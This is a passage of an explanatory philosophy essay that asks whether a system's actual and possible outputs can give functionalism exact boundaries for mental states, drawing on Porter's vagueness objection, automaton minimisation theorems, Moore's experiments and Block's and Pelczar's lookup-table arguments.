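# Whether functional output provides an exact criterion for classifying a mental state

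## What does it mean to call computational descriptions of consciousness inexact?

The output criterion is the claim that what a system outputs, or would output given different inputs, settles exactly which state the system is in. The claim matters mostly as a reply to an objection. Many theories of mind treat mental states as computational states, so that having an experience means carrying out the right computation. Some critics object that computational states have blurred physical boundaries, whereas an experience is always exactly the experience it is. They conclude that conscious states are not computational states, because nothing can be both blurred and exact. If output could make the blurred boundaries exact, the objection would lose its main support.

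Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing a red flag is a conscious state, but the flag itself is presumably not conscious. Philosophers call the felt qualities of conscious states, such as the redness experienced when seeing the flag, *qualia* (singular *quale*).

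### Functional states and microstates

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The stimulation of nerve fibres called C-fibres might play this role in humans, while something else might play it in a Martian with a silicon brain, and the Martian would still be in pain. This possibility, called multiple realisation, accounts for much of functionalism's appeal, since the rival theory that pain is a type of neural activity seems to deny pain to any creature whose brain differs enough from a human one.

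A functional state is whatever state plays a given causal role, and computational states are one kind. The early functionalists modelled the mind on a machine whose whole operation fits in a table. Each row has the form: if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>. The rows leave out what S<sub>i</sub> consists of. Mitchell Porter's forum post *Does functionalism imply dualism?* (31 January 2012) describes about the smallest machine possible, with two states, 1 and 2, that each lead to the other. Anything that swings back and forth realises this machine. Porter's examples are the Earth, which moves nearer to the Sun and then farther away, and his own habit of joining a web forum, quitting it and coming back.

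A microstate is a complete physical description of a system at one moment, down to its smallest parts. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies continuously between about 147 and 152 million kilometres, so even if distance were the only thing that mattered, there would be infinitely many microstates, and Porter's machine has only two computational states to cover them all. In general, let Σ be the set of all microstates a system could be in. A computational description is a function *f* from Σ to a short list of computational states, and it maps very many microstates to the same computational state. Saying that the machine is in state 1 means that its microstate lies in the region of Σ that *f* maps to 1.

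Engineers want this grouping. A memory chip, for example, works because small differences in electric charge don't change the digit it stores. But the machine table doesn't specify where one region of Σ ends and the next begins, just as the word "near" doesn't specify the distance at which the Earth would stop being near the Sun.

### Exact boundaries and arbitrary ones

A term is vague if it allows borderline cases, in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The usual example is "bald". Someone with no hair is bald and someone with a full head of hair is not, but no single hair seems to make the difference. This leads to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Someone with zero hairs is bald. If someone with *n* hairs is bald, so is someone with *n* + 1. Therefore someone with a hundred thousand hairs is bald. Nobody accepts this conclusion, and a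 common diagnosis is that "bald" has no sharp boundary.

Someone could give the word "bald" an exact boundary. Suppose a medical association defines a bald person as someone with fewer than 10,000 hairs. Every head then falls on one side or the other, but the boundary is arbitrary because there is no reason to put it at 10,000 rather than 9,999.

People who complain about blurred boundaries often confuse being inexact with being arbitrary. The voting age is exact to the day, but it is partly arbitrary, since no one thinks that citizens acquire political judgement overnight. Dusk has no exact beginning, but there is a good reason to place it around sunset rather than noon. The boundary between closed and open loops of string is both exact and well-founded. A loop either has a gap or it doesn't, and in topology, the mathematics that ignores size and bending, a loop with the tiniest gap is no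 more closed than a straight piece of string. A boundary can also be exact and well-founded without anyone knowing where it lies.

### Porter's charge

Porter has pressed the inexactness charge in forum discussions for years, sometimes under the name of a sorites problem for functionalist theories of qualia. He restated it on 27 April 2025 in a comment on Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, an essay posted the day before. States of consciousness, he wrote there, must have a kind of "ontological exactness", while computational states are somewhat vague from a microphysical point of view unless someone makes them exact in an arbitrary way. In numbered steps the argument is this:

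1. For every physically possible state there is a fact about which conscious state, if any, is present.
2. Functional states, which theorists define by bulk quantities or by reliable performance, have borderline cases.
3. Any exact line through those borderline cases is arbitrary.
4. So conscious states are not functional states.

"Physically possible" in premise 1 includes arrangements of particles that no brain will ever enter. The words "if any" allow for states with no consciousness. The premise also allows consciousness to come in degrees, as long as each microstate has some exact degree of it. In premise 2, a bulk quantity is a total or an average over many small parts, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane.

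Porter's main illustration is an imagined theory on which the difference between experiencing one shade of red and the next is the difference between 4,000 and 4,001 firing colour neurons. These whole numbers depend on how the theory defines "colour neuron" and "firing". It might require a colour neuron to have at least 10 receptors of the appropriate kind, which would exclude a cell with 9. A neuron signals by means of an action potential, an electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre, the axon, but sometimes there is only a local disturbance that dies away. The theory might therefore count a neuron as firing only if the pulse travels the whole length of the axon. If a brain has 4,000 clear cases of firing colour neurons and one more firing cell with 9 receptors, which shade its owner sees depends on whether the theorist set the minimum at 9 receptors or 10.

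The figures are invented, and nobody has found a shade of red that depends on a single cell. They show what such a theory would have to look like if it were completely exact. Functionalism defines a state by its role and leaves the neuron count to whatever plays that role, so a functionalist might object that the example doesn't apply to it. That is a fair point, but roles are inexact too. In the toy theory of pain, injury *tends* to cause the state and the state *tends* to produce wincing. A state that leads to wincing 99 times in 100 presumably qualifies. One that does so 50 times in 100 is harder to classify, and the theory gives no threshold. This is why premise 2 mentions reliable performance as well as bulk quantities.

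A second example illustrates premise 3. Suppose that a flash of red in the visual field depends on how many copies of a certain biomolecule take part in a process. With none or one there is no flash, and with 1,000 there is. Porter lines up 1,000 people, so that person 1 has one molecule taking part, person 2 has two, and so on, and asks whether person 234 and person 569 see the flash. Someone who answers that there is no definite threshold must say that these people neither have the experience nor lack it, which Porter regards as absurd. The alternative is to choose a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone below 200 clearly lacks the flash and everyone above 600 clearly has it. The first person to see red could then be any number from 200 to 601, which gives 402 theories that agree about every clear case, and the functional account provides no reason to prefer one to another.

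Premises 1 and 2 together imply that pain is not the functional state F. If being in pain were the same as being in F, whatever held of one would hold of the other. But when a system's microstate is on the blurred edge of F, there is no fact about whether the system is in F, while by premise 1 there is a fact about whether it is in pain. A functionalist could respond by replacing F with an exact state F* that agrees with it in all the clear cases. Premise 3 is meant to rule this out, but it does so less firmly, because an arbitrary line is not a contradiction. The flash might simply begin at 417 molecules, much as some constants of physics have the values they have for no known reason.

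Porter's wording allows for this, since he treats the arbitrariness as evidence that functionalism is the wrong sort of theory, not as a disproof. He could make a stronger claim, because he also points out that such lines have no functional consequence. If 416 molecules and 417 molecules serve the same function in the brain, and only the second brings a flash of red, then something other than their function makes the difference between seeing red and not seeing it. A believer in brute physical laws could accept that, but a functionalist could not accept it without giving up functionalism on the point in dispute.

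### What the charge leaves alone

The conclusion in step 4 is broader than what Porter needs or believes. He has said that a theory of consciousness could be both functional and exact if it rested on exact microphysical properties, such as topological quantum numbers, which do not vary by degrees, just as a loop is either closed or open. He has also said that an inexact mapping from brain to experience need not be false and may only be incomplete. He objects to functionalists who think no exact completion is necessary, even in principle.

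He also does not object to computational descriptions of most of the brain that are as loose as an engineer's description of a computer. He suspects that much of the brain works as an unconscious coprocessor for the conscious part.

The charge is also distinct from Parra's complaint that computational models leave out too much biology. The usual artificial neuron omits, for example, the influence real neurons have on each other through electric fields. Porter replied in his comment that such processes do not challenge the computational theory of mind, because they only call for a finer-grained simulation. Replying on 6 May 2025, Parra agreed that vagueness is central to the case, but thought Porter had underestimated the importance of the missing detail. If consciousness is a particular physical substance, then an emulation that abstracts from the finer levels does not contain it. Porter's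 reply seems right about his own argument, because adding detail to a computational description gives it more states and smaller regions of Σ, which still have edges.

In his 2012 post, Porter also makes two complaints that would stand even if every computational state had an exact boundary. The first is that a description in terms of particles or state machines contains nothing that is actually green. The second is that computational states have no meaning of their own, so relabelling state 1 as "CloseToTheSun" does not make it about the Sun. A defence of the output criterion does not have to answer these complaints, and would not incidentally answer them.

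In July 2017 Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for mathematical descriptions of experience, criticised the functionalism of the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that worked on reducing suffering. Brian Tomasik, a founder of the Berlin group, had argued that "consciousness" is a category like "life" or "table", whose boundaries people draw for themselves. Johnson replied that no fact can then settle who suffers. Tomasik believes that non-human animals suffer a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also holds a computational view, is confident that they do not. Johnson saw no principled way for either to correct the other.

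Johnson's more radical example is a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation of the moving kernels, shaking the bag simulates a person being tortured, while under other interpretations it does not. This goes well beyond Porter's worry about borderline states that lie between clear cases, because it leaves no clear cases. It also requires functionalists to accept any interpretation, which they have some reason to refuse if they define mental states by their causal roles. The disagreement about animals is weaker evidence, since people can disagree for a long time about questions that have exact answers.

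### Why a transistor gets away with it

A transistor is an electronic switch whose electrical state represents a 0 or a 1 in a digital computer. Porter describes a simplified transistor whose state is the number of electrons present, ordinarily either 0 or 1,000. With 0 electrons it reliably functions as a 0, and with 1,000 it reliably functions as a 1. With 569 it may be unstable and function as neither.

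The transistor has a borderline case, as the line of people did at person 569, but Porter accepts it for two reasons. First, people care only about what the transistor does, so its behaviour is the ultimate test of whether it "means" 0 or 1, and no further fact about the device bears on the question. Second, a transistor has to work under the conditions it will meet in its operating life, and a competent designer ensures that 569 electrons almost never occur. We consider later whether rarity could also excuse the intermediate states of a brain.

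Porter says neither excuse is available for a conscious state, because it belongs to its owner intrinsically. A banknote's value of ten pounds depends on how people treat it, but its weight of one gram does not. In his view, the transistor's being a 1 is like the banknote's value, and a person's seeing red is like its weight. He argues that if conscious states were a matter of ascription, people would exist only as rough concepts in somebody's model of them.

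This contrast is weaker than it looks. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, and an engineer could swap the labels, but one transistor affects the next however anyone labels the voltages. Functionalists mean causal facts like this when they say that someone is in pain if and only if they are in a state that plays the pain role. They can therefore grant Porter that experiences do not depend on ascription while denying that functional states do.

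Porter concedes that a device with messy physical insides can be in a definite computational state because of its behaviour. This concession then creates a problem for his argument. Suppose the transistor's output switches from 0 to 1 when the count goes from 568 electrons to 569. The line between the two states would be exact, and it would not be arbitrary, because the output changes there. Premise 3 would then be false of transistors. If neurons or whole brains worked the same way, it would be false of them too, and the functionalist could have exact states without choosing among 402 theories.

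In his April 2025 comment, Porter listed this reply among the challenges his argument still had to answer more precisely: "doesn't functional output provide an exact criterion for categorizing a state?" He had resisted the idea before, partly because he thinks behaviour is the wrong kind of thing to settle an intrinsic fact, and partly because he thinks outputs have borderline cases of their own, which he tried to show with an imaginary computer made of orbiting masses.

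## In what sense can a system's output fix its state?

Some things are defined by what they do. *What is Functionalism?* (Block 1996) gives the example of a carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine. At the scale of atoms a carburettor has no exact surface, because the metal gives way gradually to a film of oil and then to air, but it is still clear whether an engine has one. If mental states are also defined by what they do, it may likewise be clear whether a system has one, despite the state's blurred physical boundaries.

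The output criterion turns this thought into an argument:

1. Which functional state a system is in depends only on what the system does and would do.
2. So two microstates that would do the same things in all circumstances belong to the same functional state, and two that would do different things in some circumstance belong to different ones.
3. For any two microstates, either there is such a circumstance or there is not.
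4. So every microstate belongs to exactly one functional state.

If the argument works, there is nothing left over to be inexact about.

Functionalists have rarely, if ever, defended the criterion in these words. It appears mainly as a reply that critics such as Porter anticipate and try to rebut. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) comes close to defending it by applying to consciousness the rule that two states are equivalent when their future behaviour would be identical under every possible history of inputs. But the paper addresses the objection that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton under some mapping, not Porter's objection.

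Daniel Dennett defended something like the "nothing left over" part in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), which compares consciousness to fame. Jim has written a remarkable first novel, and a magazine cover and a television appearance are arranged, but then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up the world's attention for a month. Jim has everything that is normally enough for fame, but he does not become famous, because fame just is the attention and influence that normally follow. Dennett thinks that a piece of information in the brain is likewise conscious if it gains enough influence over memory, evaluation, action and so on, and that there is no further quality it might have or lack. The philosopher Brian Epstein (2025) describes this as a fine-grained functionalism, on which the science covers everything that makes a difference anywhere in a cognitive system's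 activity and nothing else.

Dennett's view supports the output criterion less than it might appear to. He means influence that is mostly inside the brain and actually occurs, whereas the criterion also counts what a system would do. Fame also has borderline cases, such as someone whom half a town recognises, and if consciousness is like fame, we should expect it to have them too. Even if there is no hidden extra fact about consciousness, the remaining facts may still be inexact.

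### What counts as output

A system's output at a single moment is not enough to fix its state. A pocket calculator may display 0 whether its memory holds a 5 or a 7, and a person in severe pain may lie as still as a person asleep. Any serious version of the criterion has to include what the system would do in other circumstances.

Logical behaviourism took this step by holding that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about dispositions to behave. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, "Henry has a toothache" would mean that Henry is disposed, other things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw, and "Amelia is thirsty" would mean that she is disposed to drink water if someone offers it. But people can have the mental state without the disposition. Gene may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in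 the rain. A skilled actor can also acquire the disposition to behave as if in pain without feeling any. Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm concluded in the 1950s that what a belief or a pain leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want.

This objection refutes the attempt to pair each mental state with its own behaviour, but it leaves open whether everything a person would do, under every possible input, fixes their whole state of mind. Gene and someone who hates getting wet might both leave their umbrellas at home today, but they would answer differently if asked about it and behave differently in other weather.

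In Hilary Putnam's machine functionalism of the 1960s, a mental state is a whole state of the system, one of the states S<sub>1</sub>, ..., S<sub>n</sub> in a machine table. The table specifies each state by its relations to inputs, outputs and the other states. Believing that it will rain becomes a disposition to take an umbrella after seeing the forecast if one also wants to stay dry. Putnam thought the best model was a probabilistic automaton, whose table gives the probability of each next state and each output. This would replace the word "tends" in the toy theory of pain with exact probabilities, but the table would still not specify which rows are pain.

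One could also count the outputs of each component. A neuron passes pulses to other neurons, and a transistor passes a voltage to the next transistor, even when nothing reaches a muscle or a screen. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) adopts an internal criterion of this kind, defining a computational state by its role within the mechanism, regardless of what an observer calls it. This criterion distinguishes many more states, but it requires deciding what the components are. If they are cells, a cell with 9 receptors and a cell with 10 count as the same whenever they send the same pulses, but if they are receptors, the two cells differ. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* grants that any scientific account of a system requires choosing variables and boundaries.

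The most inclusive version uses the whole causal role of a state, meaning its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. David Lewis and David Armstrong analysed mental concepts in this way, and in 1972 Lewis gave a general method for writing the definitions, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. Block explains the method with a machine that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. In state S<sub>1</sub>, a 1 makes it output "Odd" and go to S<sub>2</sub>. In S<sub>2</sub>, a 1 makes it output "Even" and go back to S<sub>1</sub>. The definition of S<sub>1</sub> is then:

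*x* is in S<sub>1</sub> if and only if there are properties P and Q such that *x* has P; if *x* has P and receives a 1, it outputs "Odd" and comes to have Q; and if *x* has Q and receives a 1, it outputs "Even" and comes to have P.

The definition does not mention S<sub>1</sub> or S<sub>2</sub> on its right-hand side. P and Q could be positions of a gear wheel or charges in a circuit. The same procedure works for a psychological theory T with *n* mental terms. If "pain" is the 17th of them, then

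*x* is in pain if and only if ∃F<sub>1</sub>...∃F<sub>n</sub> [T(F<sub>1</sub>, ..., F<sub>n</sub>, i<sub>1</sub>, ..., o<sub>1</sub>, ...) and *x* is in F<sub>17</sub>].

The F's are variables, so no mental terms remain, but the terms for inputs (i<sub>1</sub> and so on) and outputs (o<sub>1</sub> and so on) do. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists have tended to treat mental terms quite differently from input and output terms. In the 1996 article, Block describes the resulting structures as "tacked down to reality only at the inputs and outputs". This helps the output criterion if inputs and outputs are exact. If they are not, nothing else in the definition can make it exact, since the rest consists of variables and causal relations.

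Lewis thought that having pain is having some state that plays the pain role, but that the word "pain" refers to whatever state plays that role, as "the winning number" refers to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. In humans, pain would be a certain brain state, and in a robot it might be a state of a circuit. The criterion is less convincing for pain in this sense, because the brain state has its own physical boundaries and the role is only a way of identifying it. The "nothing left over" argument suits a functionalist who says that being in pain consists only in the role.

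The whole-role version is also more demanding than a version based only on the system's inputs and outputs. If the theory requires pain to cause a separate state of anxiety, then a system without any such state is not in pain, even if it would wince and moan in all the same circumstances. Critics have used this difference against input-output functionalism, citing imaginary machines such as Blockhead, which produces intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. But input-output functionalism has a large advantage here, because mathematicians have worked out exactly how much the outputs determine.

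### Telling states apart by their outputs

A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, define one by three things:

- a finite, nonempty set S of states;
- a transition function T, where T(*s*, *i*) is the state that the machine goes to from state *s* on receiving input *i*;
- an output function F, where F(*s*) is the output that the machine gives while it is in state *s*.

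The sets of possible inputs and outputs are finite too, and the machine is deterministic, so each combination of state and input leads to exactly one next state. (Block's machine gives its outputs during transitions between states, but this difference doesn't matter here.) Suppose the machine starts in state *s* and receives a sequence of inputs *w*. The response R(*s*, *w*) is the whole sequence of outputs, beginning with F(*s*), which the machine gives before any input arrives.

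Calude and colleagues give an example of a machine with three states, *s*, *p* and *q*, and two inputs, *a* and *b*. The outputs are F(*s*) = 0, F(*p*) = 0 and F(*q*) = 1. Input *a* moves the machine from *s* to *p*, from *p* to *q*, and from *q* back to *s*. The table below shows the response to the input sequence *aab* from each starting state.

| Starting state | Output at the start | After *a* | After *aa* | After *aab* |
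|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *p* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *q* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who looks only at the present output can recognise *q*, but cannot tell *s* from *p*, since both give 0. A single *a* separates them, because the observer sees 0 and then 0 from *s*, but 0 and then 1 from *p*. The two states differed before the test, even though no output had yet shown it, because the difference consisted in what the machine would do.

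Two states are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. In symbols, *s* ≡ *t* if and only if R(*s*, *w*) = R(*t*, *w*) for all *w*. No two states of the three-state machine are equivalent.

A simple procedure can check whether two states of a finite machine with a known table are equivalent, even though there are infinitely many sequences of inputs. It first groups the states by their present outputs, which in the example gives {*s*, *p*} and {*q*}. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input. Here *s* and *p* have to separate, because *a* takes *s* to *p*, in the first group, and *p* to *q*, in the second. This step repeats until a round produces no new split. Every round but the last adds at least one group, and a machine with *r* states can't have more than *r* groups, so the procedure always stops. The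 Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* gives the corresponding result for tests. If all the states of an *r*-state machine are distinct in this sense, an experiment of length *r* − 1 is enough to tell any two of them apart.

### Merging equivalent states

If some states are equivalent, the machine has more states than its behaviour requires. Calude and colleagues show how to remove the surplus. For each state *s*, let [*s*] be the set of all states equivalent to *s*, including *s* itself. These sets are the states of a new machine, whose output in [*s*] is F(*s*). Input *i* takes the new machine from [*s*] to [T(*s*, *i*)].

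This only makes sense if the calculation gives the same result whichever state we pick from a set of equivalent states. The outputs agree because equivalent states give the same output before any input arrives. The transitions agree because, if *s* and *t* are equivalent, the states they move to on input *i* are also equivalent. Otherwise some input sequence *w* would produce different outputs from those two later states, so *i* followed by *w* would produce different outputs from *s* and *t*.

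The new machine gives all the same responses as the old one, and no machine with fewer states can do so. Calude and colleagues also prove that it is unique up to isomorphism, so any other machine with the same responses and equally few states differs from it only in the names of its states. This is because each state of one minimal machine can be paired with the state of the other that gives the same responses. Two states of the same minimal machine never have the same responses, so the pairing is one to one, and it must also respect the transitions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* relies on a similar theorem, which states that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour determine isomorphic canonical structures.

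This result makes the argument for the output criterion much more precise. If a system's inputs and outputs come in distinct kinds, and each microstate in Σ gives a definite sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs, we can group two microstates together if and only if all of these output sequences match. Every microstate then belongs to exactly one group, so there are no borderline cases. The boundaries are not arbitrary either, because two microstates in different groups would respond differently to at least one possible sequence of inputs. No programmer has to choose the groups, and people who call the states by different names will still find the same groups.

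However, the groups may be too fine for a theory of consciousness. Machine-table states are total states of a system, and any difference in possible behaviour makes them different states. Suppose Ann learns a new telephone number. She would now answer at least one question differently, so she is in a different total state, even while she is looking at a sunset and not thinking about telephones. It would be surprising if the sunset had to look different to her. Block describes a related problem that he and Jerry Fodor noticed. When people stub a toe, some say "damn" and others say "darn", and if that difference can be mentally significant, a functional theory has to include it. Every state connected with those words then differs too, so two such people turn out to share almost no mental states.

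A functionalist can naturally respond that many total states count as pain, and many as seeing the same sunset, but must then say which ones. The theorem determines exactly which total state Ann is in, but it gives no rule for grouping total states into kinds such as pain. If the grouping has vague boundaries, Porter can raise his objection again. A functionalist might avoid this by matching each complete experience, rather than each general kind of experience, to one total state. This would keep the boundaries exact, but it would imply that learning a telephone number changes what it is like to look at a sunset.

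### What outputs leave open

Merging equivalent states removes any internal difference that never affects an output. Calude and colleagues give about the simplest possible case. One machine has two states, *p* and *q*. Both give the output 0, and the only input, *a*, leaves the machine in its current state. A second machine has a single state, which also gives 0 and stays the same on *a*. Nobody could tell these machines apart by their outputs, and merging *p* and *q* turns the first into the second.

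We can picture the first machine as a box with an indicator that always reads 0 and a switch inside that is not connected to anything. Whether the switch is up or down is an exact physical fact about the box, but under the output criterion the box is in the same state either way. If a conscious experience depended on the position of the switch, the criterion would still be exact, but it would give the wrong answer. Machines can also differ in how they get from state to state in ways that their output does not reveal. Calude and colleagues draw two ten-state machines that can each reproduce every response of the other, although neither can be mapped onto the other in a way that preserves both the responses and the transitions.

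A functionalist can easily ignore a disconnected switch, as Dennett presumably would, because it does nothing. It is harder to ignore internal differences that have large effects inside the system but cancel out before they reach the output. Michael Pelczar's view that only input-output properties matter requires ignoring those too.

Outputs also limit what an observer can find out about a system's state. Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956) that in some machines, any two states give different responses to some test, yet no single experiment reveals which state the machine started in, because testing the machine changes its state. The following four-state machine has this property.

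| State | Output | Next state on *a* | Next state on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

State 4 is the only state whose initial output is 1. Input *a* separates state 1 from state 2, because it leads to an output of 1 from the first and 0 from the second. Input *b* separates state 1 from state 3 in the same way. But if the machine is in state 1, the observer can't make both distinctions. Beginning with *a* sends both states 1 and 3 to state 4, so no later output can show which of the two the machine started in. Beginning with *b* sends both states 1 and 2 to state 3, so the observer can no longer tell those two apart.

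The observer can avoid this problem by using two copies of the machine in the same state, or by resetting one machine between tests. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls these multiple experiments. If one copy receives *a* and the other receives *b*, the two outputs together identify which of the four states the machine started in. Nobody can do this with a person, because it would require a second brain in the same microstate or a way to return the first brain to its earlier microstate.

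Moore's result is about what an observer can know, whereas Porter's charge is about what there is to know. The machine in the example was in state 1 all along, and there was a definite fact about what it would have done on each input. A functionalist can accept that some conscious states are impossible to identify from outside, just as we accept that a coin at the bottom of the sea lies heads up or tails up even though nobody can see which.

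A second theorem of Moore's creates a similar difficulty for anyone who does not already have the machine table. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains that finite observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. A machine that has given 0 after each of a thousand inputs may have one state and give 0 forever, or it may have a million and one states and give a 1 after the millionth input. So a state is fixed by all the outputs the machine could give, most of which never occur. An observer's record of what a brain has done will always be consistent with many different machines.

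The possible outputs are also necessary for another reason. Block imagines someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice and then pairs the bucket's configuration at the first shout with S<sub>1</sub> and its configuration at the second with S<sub>2</sub>. If the heat the bucket absorbs or gives off counts as "Odd" at the first shout and "Even" at the second, the bucket has matched the behaviour of the parity machine. Block answers that a genuine realisation must also satisfy the table's conditionals about inputs it did not receive. The person paired the bucket's configurations with the machine's states only afterwards, and there is no reason to think the bucket would have given the right outputs for a different series of inputs.

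### Discrete inputs and outputs

The theorem about minimal machines assumes a finite list of outputs. Any two outputs on the list are either the same or different, so any two states are either equivalent or not. The theorem therefore gives an exact classification of states only if the outputs are already exactly classified.

Sameness of output must be transitive if it is to divide microstates into groups. Suppose a component's output is a voltage, which can vary continuously, and we count two voltages as the same output if they differ by no more than 0.1 volts. Then 1.00 and 1.08 volts are the same output, and so are 1.08 and 1.16 volts, but 1.00 and 1.16 volts are not. As in the sorites paradox, a series of small differences adds up to a large one, so this standard does not divide the voltages, or the microstates that produce them, into groups.

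Counting two voltages as the same only if they are exactly equal would restore the division. But the slightest difference in voltage would make a different state, so two brains would hardly ever be in the same one, and functionalism would lose most of the benefit of multiple realisation. The other option is to set a cut-off, so that anything below 1.1 volts counts as 0 and anything above it counts as 1. Engineers do this all the time, but a functionalist who does it has to explain why the cut-off is at 1.1 volts and not at 1.11, which the output criterion was supposed to determine.

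Functionalism does not assume that inputs and outputs are discrete. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes among the bare claim that mental states are functional states, computational functionalism, and digital computational functionalism. He points out that functionalism alone doesn't imply that a digital computer with the right program could be conscious, though people often say it does. Nor does functionalism alone make the theorem about minimal machines apply to mental states, since someone could hold that pain is a causal role whose causes and effects vary continuously.

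The outputs a system would produce therefore fix its state exactly, but only up to behavioural equivalence, and only if its inputs and outputs are already discrete. Step 3 of the argument for the criterion assumes this discreteness, since it holds that any two microstates either would or would not do the same things.

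## Must two systems with the same outputs have the same mental states?

The output criterion leaves out any internal activity that cancels out before it reaches the output, and some of that activity might be thought or experience. If two systems can behave identically while only one of them has a mind, then even an exact classification by output doesn't classify mental states.

### A conversation from a lookup table

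Ned Block described the best-known candidate for a system with the same outputs as a person but different mental states in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A judge and a machine take turns typing for an hour. Programmers have already written down every conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's reply, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead.

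Blockhead, a machine imagined by Ned Block, would answer sensibly whatever a judge typed during an hour-long conversation, so for that hour it has the same conversational dispositions as an intelligent person. But it only searches a list of stored conversations. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it. Nobody could build the machine, because there are far more possible conversations than atoms in the observable universe, but Block only needed it to be possible in principle.

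Block's argument was about intelligence, but many people find it just as obvious that a lookup table has no experiences. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, treats a lookup table as having minimal potential for consciousness, since it has almost no internal workings for a theory of consciousness to refer to. Hoel recommends designing AI systems to be more like lookup tables, partly so that they cannot suffer. If a system's outputs settle which conscious state it is in, this redesign would make no difference to the systems' experiences unless it also changed what they would do.

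In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version of Blockhead with a human body. Surgeons remove a person's brain and fit a radio link to each severed nerve, so that the body's sense organs and muscles exchange signals with a computer. The computer runs an Excel workbook with an enormous number of sheets, each with three columns. At each moment, the computer finds the row on the open sheet whose first column matches the incoming sensory signals. The second column gives the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. A workbook with only one sheet would always respond to the same input in the same way, so the body could never learn anything. With enough sheets, the body would behave in any circumstances exactly as it would have with its original brain.

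This workbook is a machine table of the kind Putnam used, with each sheet as a state. If the brain is a deterministic machine with discrete inputs and outputs, then merging the equivalent states within each would reduce the brain and the workbook to the same minimal machine, apart from the names of the states. The theorem that made the output criterion precise therefore gives no way to tell the person from the workbook.

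Pelczar thinks this is the right result. On the more common view, which he calls mainstream functionalism, having a mind depends on detailed neuron-level processing throughout the brain. This includes the brain's internal wiring, which lies between the neurons that receive signals from the body and those that send signals back. Mainstream functionalists would accept that a silicon brain that copied this processing had a mind, but they regard the person with the workbook as a mindless machine. Input-output functionalists believe this person has a mind indistinguishable from the original one.

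### The causal and evolutionary arguments

Pelczar treats cognition and experience separately. He says that your zombie twin, an imaginary physical duplicate of you who has no experiences, would share your cognitive properties, such as being intelligent, wanting to escape from a tiger and believing that voles are mammals. He argues that we posit beliefs and desires to explain what people do, but don't posit our own experiences in this way. He concludes that to find beliefs and desires, we should look for whatever fits that explanatory role.

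His causal argument has two premises. The first is that our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for our mind-like behaviour and dispositions, such as the disposition to say that voles are mammals. The second is that the brain's input-output features are the ones primarily responsible for that behaviour and those dispositions. He concludes that our cognitive features are input-output features.

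Pelczar calls a feature "primarily responsible" if it is typically the immediate cause of the behaviour or directly sustains the disposition. The word "immediate" matters a great deal, because when someone sees a tiger and runs, the last event in the brain is a pattern of activity in motor neurons. A mainstream functionalist can say that the belief about the tiger is a less direct cause of the running, and explains why the motor neurons respond to the sensory neurons in this way. We often name indirect causes. For example, a driver's decision to stop causes the car to stop, although the brake pads act on the wheels more directly.

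The evolutionary argument starts from the idea that brains evolved for cognition as lungs evolved for breathing. Natural selection favours genes for a certain kind of brain mainly because that brain makes the body behave advantageously. Internal wiring affects behaviour only by affecting how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. So selection favoured our brains mainly for their input-output properties. If those are also our cognitive properties, cognition consists of input-output properties. Pelczar acknowledges that selection also favours durable and energy-efficient brains, but it favours these traits in every organ.

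However, selecting a trait for its effect doesn't make the trait identical to the effect. Thick fur evolved because it keeps animals warm, but being furry is not the same as being warm. Likewise, cognition could be the way brains produce useful behaviour, and another device could produce the same behaviour without it. Pelczar accepts that neither argument rules this out. But he thinks his opponents still need a good reason to believe that cognition requires a particular kind of internal wiring, and he tries to show that their reasons fail.

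David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead is static. How a person responds on Tuesday depends on what has happened to them and what they have thought since Monday, whereas the programmers wrote all of Blockhead's responses in advance. Pelczar replies that the sheet open on Tuesday also depends on Monday's inputs. He also asks us to suppose that a demon listed every possible state of your brain before you were born, and that at each moment it consults the list and moves your brain into the next state. You would still have beliefs and desires, he argues, so the fact that Blockhead's sheets were written in advance does not rule out its having them.

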